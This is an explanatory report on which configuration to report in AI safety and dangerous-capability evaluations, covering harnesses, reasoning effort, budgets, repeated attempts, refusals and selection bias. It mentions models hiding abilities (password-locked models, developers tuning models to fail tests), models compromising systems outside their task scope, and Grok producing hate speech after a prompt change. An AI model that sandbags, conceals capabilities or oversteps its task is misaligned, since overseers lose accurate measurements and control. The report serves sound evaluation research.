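# Which configuration to report in safety and dangerous-capability evaluations

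## What is a configuration, and why does one model get many scores?

Safety and dangerous-capability evaluations test how safely an AI model behaves and how much harm it could do. Developers, government institutes and independent testing groups run them before a model's release. A typical evaluation gives the model a fixed set of tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and reports the share that the model completes successfully. Developers use the results to decide what protections a model needs before release.

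Nobody can test a model by itself. Someone has to write its instructions, choose its tools, limit how long it may work and decide whether the filters against misuse stay on. Changing any of these can change the score while the model stays the same, yet the published score usually looks like a fact about the model alone. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard practice for agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task over many steps. Each pair of model and benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) gets one score, which is credited entirely to the model.

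A configuration is everything besides the tasks that determines a test result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines it almost the same way, as the "exact tested system and evaluation conditions, beyond the model name". A benchmark's name doesn't specify the configuration either. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes how Anthropic reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, with reasoning turned off for Claude 4 and on for Claude Opus 4.6, while OpenAI reported results under the same benchmark name after running only 477 of the tasks.

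### The parts of a configuration

One model name can cover several versions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, received two checkpoints (saved states from training) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower, a simulated cyberattack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Developers may also keep a helpful-only variant, which they train to comply with requests, so that testers can measure ability without interference from refusals.

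The prompt matters less than one might expect, at least on simple tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, tested one open model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that average scores ranged from 74% to 80% as Epoch varied the prompt and the randomness setting. That spread is not statistically significant with so few questions, and repeated runs of an unchanged set-up varied by about as much. Epoch expects prompts to have larger effects on agents.

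An agent also needs a harness (sometimes called a scaffold), the software that gives a model its prompts, tools, memory and retries. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides it into eight components, including planning, memory, permissions and timeouts. A harness that saves progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a long task that it never completes with a simpler harness. Differences of ten points between harnesses are common on coding benchmarks.

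Giving a model tools can double its score on one benchmark and barely change it on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that on Chartography, which asks for values from specialised charts, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% when it could run code and crop the image. On GDP.pdf, a test of reading professional documents, it scored 85.4% without tools and 85.1% with the same kind of tools.

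Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model deliberates before it answers or acts. Higher effort often raises scores, but it can also lower them. On CursorBench, a coding benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored 68.0% at medium effort and 73.4% at maximum. *CaveBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about physical mechanisms from images, gave two models the same 200 questions at low and high effort. Sol's score rose from 59.5% to 74.0%, while Gemini's fell from 15.5% to 8.0%, or from 31 correct answers to 16. Not every such drop is a real effect. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a data analysis benchmark, treated several drops of under two points at higher settings as noise.

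FrontierCode, another coding benchmark, shows how more effort can cause a real decline in score. Its grading counts any change to a file outside the task as a failure, even a useful change. As effort rises, Fable 5.1 gets more of the tasks functionally right but also makes more small edits that nobody requested, so its score peaks at medium effort. A model can also start failing some questions while its total rises. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), a step from low to medium effort brought one model a net gain of 16 questions, but at medium it failed every attempt at five questions it had solved at low.

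The budget is the limit on tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), attempts, time or money. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the tasks in one cyber suite were solved only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. Tasks that take a person longer also take an agent more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

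The score also depends on how the tester counts repeated attempts. Fable 5.1 made three attempts at each of the 108 tasks in Toolathlon, a test of work across office and business software, and 77.8% of the attempts succeeded. The score is 81.5% if a task counts as solved after at least one success, and 73.1% if all three attempts must succeed. The one-success rule better fits an attacker who can retry freely, while the three-success rule better fits a firm that needs reliable work.

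Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but different safeguards. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitors and blocks that stop harmful use. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of technical command-line tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The gap is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November 2026 versions.

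With safeguards on, a score can reflect more than one model. When Fable's filters block a request, another Claude model may answer instead. In one set of Anthropic's tests, the substitute completed at least one turn in 72% of runs, but under 1% of all turns. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers of the earlier Fable 5 could not readily tell which model was answering.

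Scores also depend on the infrastructure that runs the evaluation. Anthropic traced one discrepancy in its coding scores to memory limits. Its system killed a task's workspace as soon as it exceeded its memory allowance, while the public leaderboard's system was more lenient. Epoch found that one cloud provider never received the effort setting for an open model, so low, medium and high effort performed alike. A tester who didn't notice would have concluded that effort makes no difference to that model.

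### Capability tests and behaviour tests

Most of these examples concern capability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do. A capability test might check whether a model can break into a server. A behaviour test checks whether it breaks into servers that are off limits, or helps a user who plainly intends harm.

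Another difference, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), is that more of a capability always helps a model succeed, while too much or too little of a propensity can do damage. Refusal is an obvious example of a propensity. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful requests through the API, first without a system prompt and then with its consumer app's system prompt. The system prompt raised the share of harmless responses from 94.67% to 99.53%, which cut the harmful share by a factor of about eleven. Wrongful refusals of legitimate requests also rose, from zero to 0.34%.

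Scores can vary much more when the model is an agent. OpenAI has measured how often its models compromise computer systems outside the scope of their task. Gertler and colleagues relay its preliminary finding that this rate can fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI replaces its research set-up with the harness and instructions of its products. The figure comes from one evaluation, which OpenAI built after an incident of this kind, and may not apply to other behaviours.

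"Worst case" means the highest score in a test of dangerous capability, because success at the tasks is the danger, but the lowest level of safety in a behaviour test. The same configuration may not be the worst in both senses, since a product's harness may make a model both more capable and better behaved.

The two kinds of test also get mixed up in practice. A model that refuses a dangerous task fails it, and the score alone does not show whether the model was unable to do the task or refused. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful manifestation. Tests observe performance, which a refusal lowers without changing competence. This is why developers test helpful-only variants.

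### Four results to choose from

Let s(c) be the score in configuration c, with the tasks held fixed. Zhang and colleagues write B(M, H) for the score of model M in harness H, and s(c) extends this notation to every other setting. An evaluator testing for a dangerous capability could report any of the following.

- The default result is s(d), where d is the default configuration, the settings that a user gets without changing anything. An app, a programming interface and an agent product may each have their own d.
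- The best-found result is the maximum of s(c) over T, the set of configurations that the evaluators tried.
- The worst-case result is the maximum of s(c) over R, the set of configurations that a stated adversary or deployment could reach, whether or not anyone has found them. In a behaviour test where s measures safety, it is the minimum.
- The deployment distribution gives the values of s(c) over the configurations in real use, each with a weight w(c) equal to its share of use. Its mean is the sum of w(c) × s(c).

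The best-found result depends on how hard the evaluators worked at elicitation, which means drawing out a model's strongest performance through better prompts, tools and harnesses, more computation or further training. A simple version is to run several settings and keep the top score. Epoch AI does this when it combines benchmarks into a single index, using each model's highest score across effort levels and providers.

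The worst-case result is undefined until the adversary is specified. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* points out that malicious users differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing power, and each of these changes what belongs in R. Money can partly substitute for skill. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical sophistication from the operator.

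If the adversary could reach every configuration that the evaluators tried, then T is a subset of R, and the best-found result cannot exceed the true worst case, except through sampling error. Every measured score includes some random error, and picking the highest of several tends to pick one that the error raised. The best-found result can also exceed the true worst case when evaluators test something that the adversary cannot get, such as a helpful-only variant that never leaves the company.

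### One invented model with six scores

In a hypothetical example, a developer tests one model on 100 dangerous tasks, and the developer's policy requires stronger protections if the model can complete 50% of them. That 50% is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a rule requires more protection.

| Configuration | Score | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|
| A. Consumer app | 12% | 70% |
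| B. Plain programming interface | 18% | 15% |
| C. Standard agent harness | 34% | 10% |
| D. Standard agent harness, high reasoning effort | 45% | 4% |
| E. Custom harness, ten times the budget | 58% | 1% |
| F. Helpful-only variant in the harness of E | 66% | Not deployed |

The default configuration in the consumer app scores 12%, far below the threshold. The mean weighted by use is 0.70 × 12 + 0.15 × 18 + 0.10 × 34 + 0.04 × 45 + 0.01 × 58, or 16.9%. Configuration E adds only 0.58 points to that mean, although it is the only deployed configuration in which the model exceeds the threshold. The highest score in any deployed configuration is 58%, and the highest found in any configuration is 66%. The model passes on either of the first two figures and needs stronger protections on either of the last two, so the developer can determine the verdict by choosing which figure to report.

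The table gives only lower bounds on the worst case, because a seventh configuration could score higher than the six tested. For a customer who can build a custom harness and pay for the larger budget, the worst case is at least 58%. For someone who steals the weights and trains away the refusals, it is probably at least 66%, since they could make something close to F. F scores eight points higher than E, which suggests that refusals lowered E's score. The thirteen-point difference between D and E is harder to interpret, because both the harness and the budget changed.

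Which score to publish (12%, 16.9%, 58% or 66%) depends on how readers will use it. They may want to decide whether the model crosses a danger threshold, compare it with other models, or judge what it can and cannot do. OpenAI's playbook has a similar list, with the strength of safeguards in place of the danger threshold.

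## What does a score at default settings tell us?

The same model usually comes with several sets of default settings that give different results, so an evaluator who wants to report the default result still has to choose which defaults to use.

### Four kinds of default

Most people use a model through a consumer app, where the vendor adds a system prompt (standing instructions that apply to every conversation), some tools and some filters. A programmer who calls the model through its API gets no harness and often no system prompt. The vendor's agent product, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, has a full harness for long tasks. A benchmark often has its own standard harness, which evaluators use unless they have a reason to replace it.

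A model can behave very differently with and without the consumer app's system prompt. Fable 5.1, for example, gave far fewer harmful responses with it. For agents, the harness matters more. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated computer networks when its harness used compaction, which preserves important context as a run gets longer. A standard harness without compaction would have understated what the model could do. On CORE-Bench, an agent benchmark, switching to Claude Code changed both the score and the cost. Epoch AI says the harness determines a model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, as much as the model's raw capabilities do.

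A setting left blank in an evaluation may also differ from what customers get by default. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. Starace had planned to turn reasoning on, but costs varied unpredictably in pilot runs, so the final runs left the reasoning setting blank, which the evaluation software treats as "off". Customers who use the same models in an app may get reasoning without asking for it.

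Standard harnesses also change over time. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch significantly upgraded its harness for the benchmark in February 2026. Scores from before and after that date can therefore both be "Epoch's default" even though they come from different software. "Tested at default settings" means little unless the evaluator specifies which default was used and when.

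### What the default result is good for

The best reason to report a default result is that it describes what most users experience. Many of the harms people worry about in daily use, such as hateful replies or bad advice to a teenager, happen to people who have never changed a setting. To measure those harms, evaluators should test the product at its default settings.

Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, assessed xAI's chatbot Grok with and without "Kids Mode". Even with Kids Mode on, Grok produced sexually violent language and detailed explanations of dangerous ideas. Teenagers could also easily reach the full adult product. A parent deciding whether to allow Grok can use these results, but would learn almost nothing from the highest score an expert could get from the same model in a custom harness.

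Default tests also take little work. Nobody has to spend weeks improving prompts, and a second team can repeat the test without copying a complicated private harness. This makes it practical to test every new version, including small updates that would not justify a full elicitation effort.

A third advantage is that the evaluator has less room to pick a flattering setting. Someone who can try twenty harnesses and report one can push the score in either direction. A developer can keep searching to get a high coding score, or stop early to get a low score on a dangerous task. Committing to the default removes much of this freedom, but the evaluator can still choose among the four defaults after seeing the results. Naming the default before testing would remove most of the freedom that remains.

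Default results are especially useful for regression tests, which check whether an update has made something worse. But a vendor may update the model and its harness together, and then a regression test needs one extra run to find the cause. Write B(M₁, H₁) for the score of the old model in the old harness and B(M₂, H₂) for the new model in the new one. The change that users experience splits into two parts:

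B(M₂, H₂) − B(M₁, H₁) = [B(M₂, H₂) − B(M₂, H₁)] + [B(M₂, H₁) − B(M₁, H₁)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new harness on the new model, and the second is the effect of the new model in the old harness. Suppose the share of harmless answers falls from 98% to 95% after an update, and the new model scores 97.5% in the old harness. Then the new model accounts for 0.5 points of the fall and the new harness for the other 2.5. The vendor should look first at the harness, and can probably fix it without retraining anything.

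### Refusals that look like inability

For dangerous capabilities, however, the score at default settings tends to be too low, partly because a model may refuse tasks that it could complete.

Suppose a model faces 100 dangerous tasks at default settings. It completes 40, tries and fails at 30, and refuses the other 30. The usual score is 40%. If it had attempted every task, it could have scored anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how many of the refused tasks it could do. If the capability threshold is 50%, this result doesn't show whether the model is above or below it.

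Dividing 40 by the 70 tasks that the model attempted gives 57%, but this is a fair estimate for the full set only if the refused tasks are about as hard as the rest. A model is more likely to refuse the tasks that look most dangerous, and those may also be the hardest. Testing a helpful-only variant, where the developer makes one available, is a better way to narrow the range.

At a minimum, the evaluator can count the refusals. OpenAI recommends that reports explain whether refusals affected the results and, if so, in how many samples. If the example above had 3 refusals instead of 30, the range would be only 40% to 43%, and the problem would hardly matter.

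An evaluation can reasonably count a refusal as a failure when it measures what an ordinary user would get, because a user who asks for help with an attack and is refused has not received help. But it is a mistake to treat the same score as a measure of what the model can do.

### Users who change the settings

Someone who wants to break into a network has no reason to keep the default settings. They can write a better prompt, add tools, or build a harness that lets the model check its work and try again. A score at default settings is weak evidence of how far they could get with these changes.

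In early 2025, the choice of harness could nearly double a model's score on SWE-bench Verified. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a deliberately simple harness that let it run commands, run Python code and edit files, within a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. It solved about 33% of the tasks. The best public harness known to use the same model had reached 62.2%.

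The 33% came from the researchers' own harness, which is more like a benchmark's standard harness than an app, and not from any product that Anthropic sold. The 62.2% also needs careful interpretation, because the strongest harnesses usually allowed more computation and often built in knowledge of the benchmark, with separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and retrying. Some of that work might not help on other tasks. Still, the score nearly doubled without any change to the model, and a tester who had only the 33% would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

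For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues predicted a score of 54% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they predicted 55% and 66%. They attributed the smaller gap to people having put far less effort into elicitation on Cybench. If so, a small gap between a simple harness and the best known one may only mean that few people have tried to build a better one.

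These numbers are out of date. Anthropic has released several generations of models since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and simple harnesses no longer limit models' scores on this benchmark. On September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard with 97.00% in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

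Better models only partly explain that rise. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that tasks or answers have ended up in training data. The Decoder reports that three leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but according to OpenAI, the best models' scores on its public tasks also rose quickly, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

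Harnesses can still matter even though a simple one scores 97%. At that score, a better harness can add at most three points, so the benchmark can no longer reveal a large gap, but harder tasks still can. On the harder of two levels of GAIA tasks, Starace found that Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points across three harnesses. The evaluation software's default harness did worst, and the two harnesses with a separate planning step did better. On the easier level, the spread was only 3 points.

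The size of the 28-point gap is uncertain. It leaves out runs that a software fault spoiled, and counting those runs as failures cuts the gap to 14 points. The default harness also had a different web tool from the other two, so harness structure may not explain the whole gap. Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their harness, but on the harder tasks the most capable Anthropic model in the study gained the most from a better harness. This is a reason not to expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

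### How Grok's default changed overnight

The vendor chooses the default and can change it at any time. In July 2025, the vendor changed the default for Grok on the social network X, where users can call on the chatbot in public posts.

xAI's account of the events, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, begins at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. An update to software upstream of the chatbot added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt. The next day, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases without any prompting. An AFP report, which appeared as ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025), adds that Grok suggested people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

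xAI then ran ablations, which are tests that remove or change one part at a time to find out which part matters. It blamed a few lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply "just like a human". According to xAI, these lines led Grok to go along with whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused. xAI removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

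An evaluator could have tested Grok's default correctly on July 6 and still learned nothing useful about its behavior on July 8. Reading xAI's published prompts would not have helped. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that the line about political correctness did not appear anywhere in the prompts' history, so outsiders who rebuilt the default from them would have tested a configuration that users did not have.

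Within days, xAI adjusted the prompts for Grok 4 again, as Willison records in another post. When users asked for its surname, the model had searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme, and when they asked for its opinion, it had looked up what xAI or Musk had said. PolitiFact reports that earlier in the year, users had discovered a manipulation that kept Grok from naming Musk as a spreader of misinformation.

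The explanation for the July episode comes from xAI, which had an interest in blaming a few old lines of text. Musk had also announced improvements to Grok a few days earlier, and outsiders could not check what else had changed. The episode also concerns Grok's behaviour and doesn't show that it became more capable. But a vendor can change a model's capability score at default settings just as easily. If it lowered the default reasoning effort to save money, the model might score lower on a cyberattack test, while an attacker who knew about the setting could turn it back up.

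### Codex as a common floor

A middle position is to require evaluators to start elicitation from a realistic default. OpenAI asks outside evaluators who test its models' capabilities to use Codex as a "common floor", which means running at least a baseline in the agent product that users are likely to rely on, rather than testing only through a stripped-down interface. OpenAI also gives them specific guidance on getting the strongest performance.

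This would prevent some of the worst underestimates. In the invented example from the previous section, an evaluator who had to include the standard agent harness, which scored 34%, could no longer report the plain interface's 18% as the best result found. Such a floor also gives readers a number that relates to a real product. If the model completes a dangerous task in Codex, someone with the same access and budget can probably get it to do the same. If the Codex score is above a capability threshold, the evaluator doesn't need a better harness to show that the model has crossed it.

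A low Codex score supports much weaker conclusions. The custom harness in the invented example reached 58%, so a report that stopped at 34% would still have wrongly placed the model below the 50% threshold. Including Codex guarantees only that the best result found is no lower than the Codex score. OpenAI accepts this. If scores are still improving after evaluators have pushed elicitation as far as is feasible, it wants the result reported as a lower bound, and it describes avoidable under-elicitation as "a measurement failure".

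The floor also has the other weaknesses of a default. A model that refuses dangerous tasks in Codex will have a low floor, whatever its abilities. OpenAI can change Codex between two evaluations, although the command-line version is open source, so it should be easier for evaluators to record and reuse a particular version. Codex is also the wrong default for some questions. For example, a test of the medical advice that ordinary people receive should start from the consumer app, because most of them ask there.

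In behaviour tests, OpenAI's models overstepped their tasks far less often in the harness its products use than in its research set-up, so a good score in Codex may not carry over to a customer's own harness. OpenAI leaves open how outside evaluators should test for misaligned behaviour, and says more work is needed on how harnesses affect those tests.

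## How is the best-found configuration reached, and how far can its score be trusted?

OpenAI's common floor gives evaluators a starting point but no method for improving on Codex or deciding when to stop. In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a step-by-step procedure. It is meant to estimate what a model could do with a moderate amount of further work, without the evaluator having to do all of it first.

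METR chose not to simply test a model as it comes, partly because users or thieves might improve on the default settings, and partly because a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the particular test tasks while keeping most of its underlying ability. Active elicitation makes that kind of cheating harder.

### METR's procedure

The evaluator needs two sets of tasks: a development set for improving the configuration and a test set for the final score.

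The first step is basic elicitation. At a minimum, METR wants evaluators to train the model to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent. The harness should be the best available, and should let the model reason step by step, use a command line and handle tasks too long for its context (the amount of text it can take in at once). An evaluator with several versions of the model or harness should use whichever scores highest.

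Next, the evaluator runs the development tasks and sorts the failures. METR calls a failure spurious if a small fix would remove it on nearly all tasks. Examples are a bug that cuts off the task instructions, a refusal, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. A trade-off is a failure that is easy to fix on one task, but the fix may cause failures on others. For example, an agent that checks every step makes fewer mistakes but may run out of tokens.

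Evaluators should fix every spurious failure, including any that first appear on the test set. They should try to fix real failures on the development set, but must count any that remain in the final test. They can treat trade-offs either way. METR lets development end once no spurious failures remain and the evaluator has dealt with all the major types of failure. If new types keep appearing, it can also end once the evaluator has dealt with the top five causes.

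An evaluator can fix a spurious failure on the test set in three ways: run the task again, patch the problem and continue, or count the run as a success. Counting it as a success can produce a score that the model never achieved. In the earlier example of a model that completed 40 tasks and refused 30, counting refusals as successes gives 70%, the top of the possible range. That may be sensible caution in a test of dangerous capability, but readers need to know how many of the successes the evaluator assumed.

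METR also lists warning signs. If an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on six runs of a ten-point task, the task may be ambiguous or the software may be crashing. A low success rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests the evaluator has fitted the harness to particular tasks. If the evaluator's decisions to exclude or repeat runs lower the total score, METR treats this as evidence of gaming.

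Evaluators can check the procedure by applying it to a model whose abilities they already know. One option is a password-locked model, which is trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The procedure is probably too weak if it doesn't bring out the hidden ability.

Finally, the evaluators read every test run that scored below full marks and explain what went wrong. They attest that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they don't expect another team to do significantly better. METR suggests checking this later by having another team try.

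When METR published the procedure, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three kinds of failure are distinct. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". The line between real and spurious failures is especially doubtful, because it depends on what evaluators currently know how to fix. METR's examples of real failures include difficulty compressing a long task's history to fit the model's context. Compaction, the feature that improved GPT-5.5's results on OpenAI's simulated networks, now does this routinely, so a failure that looked real in 2024 would count as spurious today.

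AISI's own protocol is a checklist under which researchers must set a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study, keep test material out of the data they use for elicitation, and report negative results as well as positive ones. AISI wants the negative results so that colleagues don't repeat failed work. They also help readers interpret the final score, because the best score from 20 attempts to improve a harness deserves less trust than the same score from a first attempt.

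### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 configurations on the same 100 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 40% with every configuration. The measured scores will differ by chance. Each has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the 20 scores will be on average 1.87 standard errors above the true rate. The expected best score is therefore 40 + 1.87 × 4.9, or about 49%.

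On average, the evaluator would report 49% for a model that can do 40%. There is about a 42% chance that at least one of the 20 configurations scores 50% or more, which would put the model over the threshold in the earlier invented example. The bias grows slowly with the number of configurations. The expected best score is about 46% with 5 configurations and 52% with 100. The bias is smaller if one configuration is much better than the others, because that one will usually score highest without any luck.

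In practice the errors are rarely independent, because evaluators run every configuration on the same tasks. If those 100 tasks happen to be unusually easy, all 20 scores rise together, which doesn't help one configuration beat another. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two configurations. Only the part of the error that they don't share affects which one wins, so the expected best score becomes 40 + 1.87 × 4.9 × √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75, this is about 44.6%, so the bias is half what it would be with independent errors. But the shared error can still make the winning score too high or too low.

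METR's separate test set removes the bias. The evaluator chooses a winner on the development tasks and then scores only that configuration on the test tasks. Its luck on the first set does not carry over to the second, so in this example its expected test score is 40%. This works only if the evaluator then leaves the configuration unchanged. An evaluator who changes the harness after a disappointing test score and tests again is using the test set for selection too. METR's rule that evaluators should fix spurious failures at test time creates some of the same risk. Repairing a crash is probably harmless, but rewriting a prompt because the agent "gave up too early" is closer to selecting on the test set.

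Splitting the tasks leaves fewer for both development and testing. With 50 test tasks instead of 100, the standard error rises from 4.9 to 6.9 points, and a smaller development set makes the evaluator more likely to pick the wrong configuration.

A separate test set also does not correct for weak elicitation. The best-found score can be too high because of selection and too low because nobody tried better configurations, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. In tests for dangerous capabilities, weak elicitation is usually the greater worry, because a score that is too low may leave a dangerous model without the protections it needs, while one that is too high leads to unnecessary protections.

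### When repeated attempts count

Allowing repeated attempts also means taking the best of several results, but here a lucky result can be a real success. If an agent breaks into a network on its seventh attempt, the attacker has access even if the eighth attempt would have failed.

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Evaluators often report pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts. According to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, pass rates of this kind are the main statistics AISI reports from its pre-release tests.

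In one test by AISI, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts. With p = 0.3, the formula gives an 83% chance of success within five attempts. But ten attempts are too few to measure p well. The 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 7% to 65%, so the chance of success within five attempts could be anything from 29% to over 99%.

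The independence assumption often fails as well. A model that lacks the knowledge a task requires will lack it on every attempt. If attempts were independent, Fable 5.1's average success rate of 77.8% on Toolathlon would mean that it solves 98.9% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. It actually solved 81.5%, because it solved most tasks every time and failed nearly a fifth of them every time. Evaluators should therefore count successes for each task instead of applying the formula to an average.

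A user can realistically make many attempts when a failure does little to set them back and they can recognise a success. Someone looking for a flaw in a program can run an agent hundreds of times on their own copy and test every flaw it reports. But in an attack on a live network, one failed attempt may alert the defenders. Someone making a biological weapon might need weeks and scarce materials to find out whether a single answer was right.

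The gain from repeated attempts can depend heavily on recognising which one succeeded. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit answer after answer to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The extra submissions added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and only 9.3 points when it didn't. Even the 9.3-point gain overstates what a user without the answer key would get, because a run counted as solved if any of its answers was correct, and the user wouldn't know which one to believe.

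Cost is another way to judge whether many attempts are realistic, and OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost per success. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives an average cost of about $10 for a run limited to 50 million tokens. At that price, a task the model completes 10% of the time costs about $100 per success. That would deter few attackers, so a 10% success rate should not reassure anyone unless failed attempts carry some other penalty.

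### How Google's score rose from 0.15 to 0.72

Counting several attempts once raised a model's score on an AI research test almost fivefold. Stein-Perlman (2025) reports in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that Google DeepMind first scored Gemini 2.5 Pro at about 0.15 on RE-Bench and later recalculated this as about 0.72. RE-Bench consists of machine learning problems that take a human practitioner several hours, such as making a training script run faster. A score of 1 matches a good human-written solution.

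Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports a new average of 0.73 and attributes the correction to "METR's methodology". The card omits the old score and the number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because a model that reaches 0.73 with the best of three attempts is much more useful than one that needs fifty.

The formula for repeated attempts does not apply to RE-Bench, because it measures how good a solution is and not just whether the model succeeded. Most of Gemini's attempts made small to moderate progress, but a few matched or beat the human-written solution, so taking the best of several raised the score a lot.

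The correction did not change Google's verdict that Gemini was below its danger threshold for accelerating AI research. Google based that verdict partly on the model's "poor median performance", and the corrected card still lists its average as roughly 10–30% of expert performance. That range can be consistent with 0.73 if it describes typical attempts. But a research team doesn't have to use a typical attempt, since it can time ten versions of a training script and keep the fastest. The median was therefore the wrong figure for ruling out a useful research assistant. A high RE-Bench score would not have proved that Gemini was one, either, because the test covers only some of the skills that AI research requires.

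Stein-Perlman reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were giving their models only one attempt at AI research tasks. Anthropic had earlier planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in one of ten attempts. It reasoned that developers can probably get a model that succeeds 10% of the time to succeed much more often. On that view, a rare success is evidence of what better configurations that nobody has built yet could do, so it matters even where an attacker would get only one attempt.

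### How much does more effort buy?

Early evidence suggested that more elicitation soon yields little further improvement. In a 2024 study, METR tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, many of them moderately easy, such as repairing a server or building a simple web service. GPT-4 scored 5% before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and 30% in the June 2023 version, which METR reports as a 26-point gain. METR then added tools, improved the prompts and trained a second model to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the score to 38%, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

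METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it well as an agent. But the gains it measured from OpenAI's training and from its own work are both uncertain. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the GPT-4 without that training, which probably made OpenAI's contribution look too large. METR could also fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's API, and full access to the weights might have made its own contribution larger. Two popular open-source harnesses did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so a poor harness could lower a score substantially even if a sophisticated one raised it only a little.

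*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Epoch AI's survey of published techniques, was less reassuring. It found that some techniques improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computation would have, at under 1% of the cost of training. Some also made the model up to about 100 times more expensive to run.

Different teams have also obtained very different scores from the same model. Stein-Perlman writes that on part of RE-Bench, Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had got 0.51. Anthropic's next model scored only 0.24 when Anthropic tested it. The difference between teams was therefore ten times the gain from the new model, though Anthropic cautioned that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable. Researchers also repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose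 from 5% to 100%. These cases show that a competent company can miss most of what its model can do, but they don't show how large the gap usually is, because Stein-Perlman chose them as examples of bad elicitation.

The largest change since 2024 is in how well models use a bigger token budget. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task, while recent models in AISI's cyber tests were still improving at 50 million. In those tests, each doubling of the budget raises the success rate by about the same number of points. AISI estimates that leading models limited to 2.5 million tokens succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take a skilled human about 2 hours. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increases that task length to about 14 hours.

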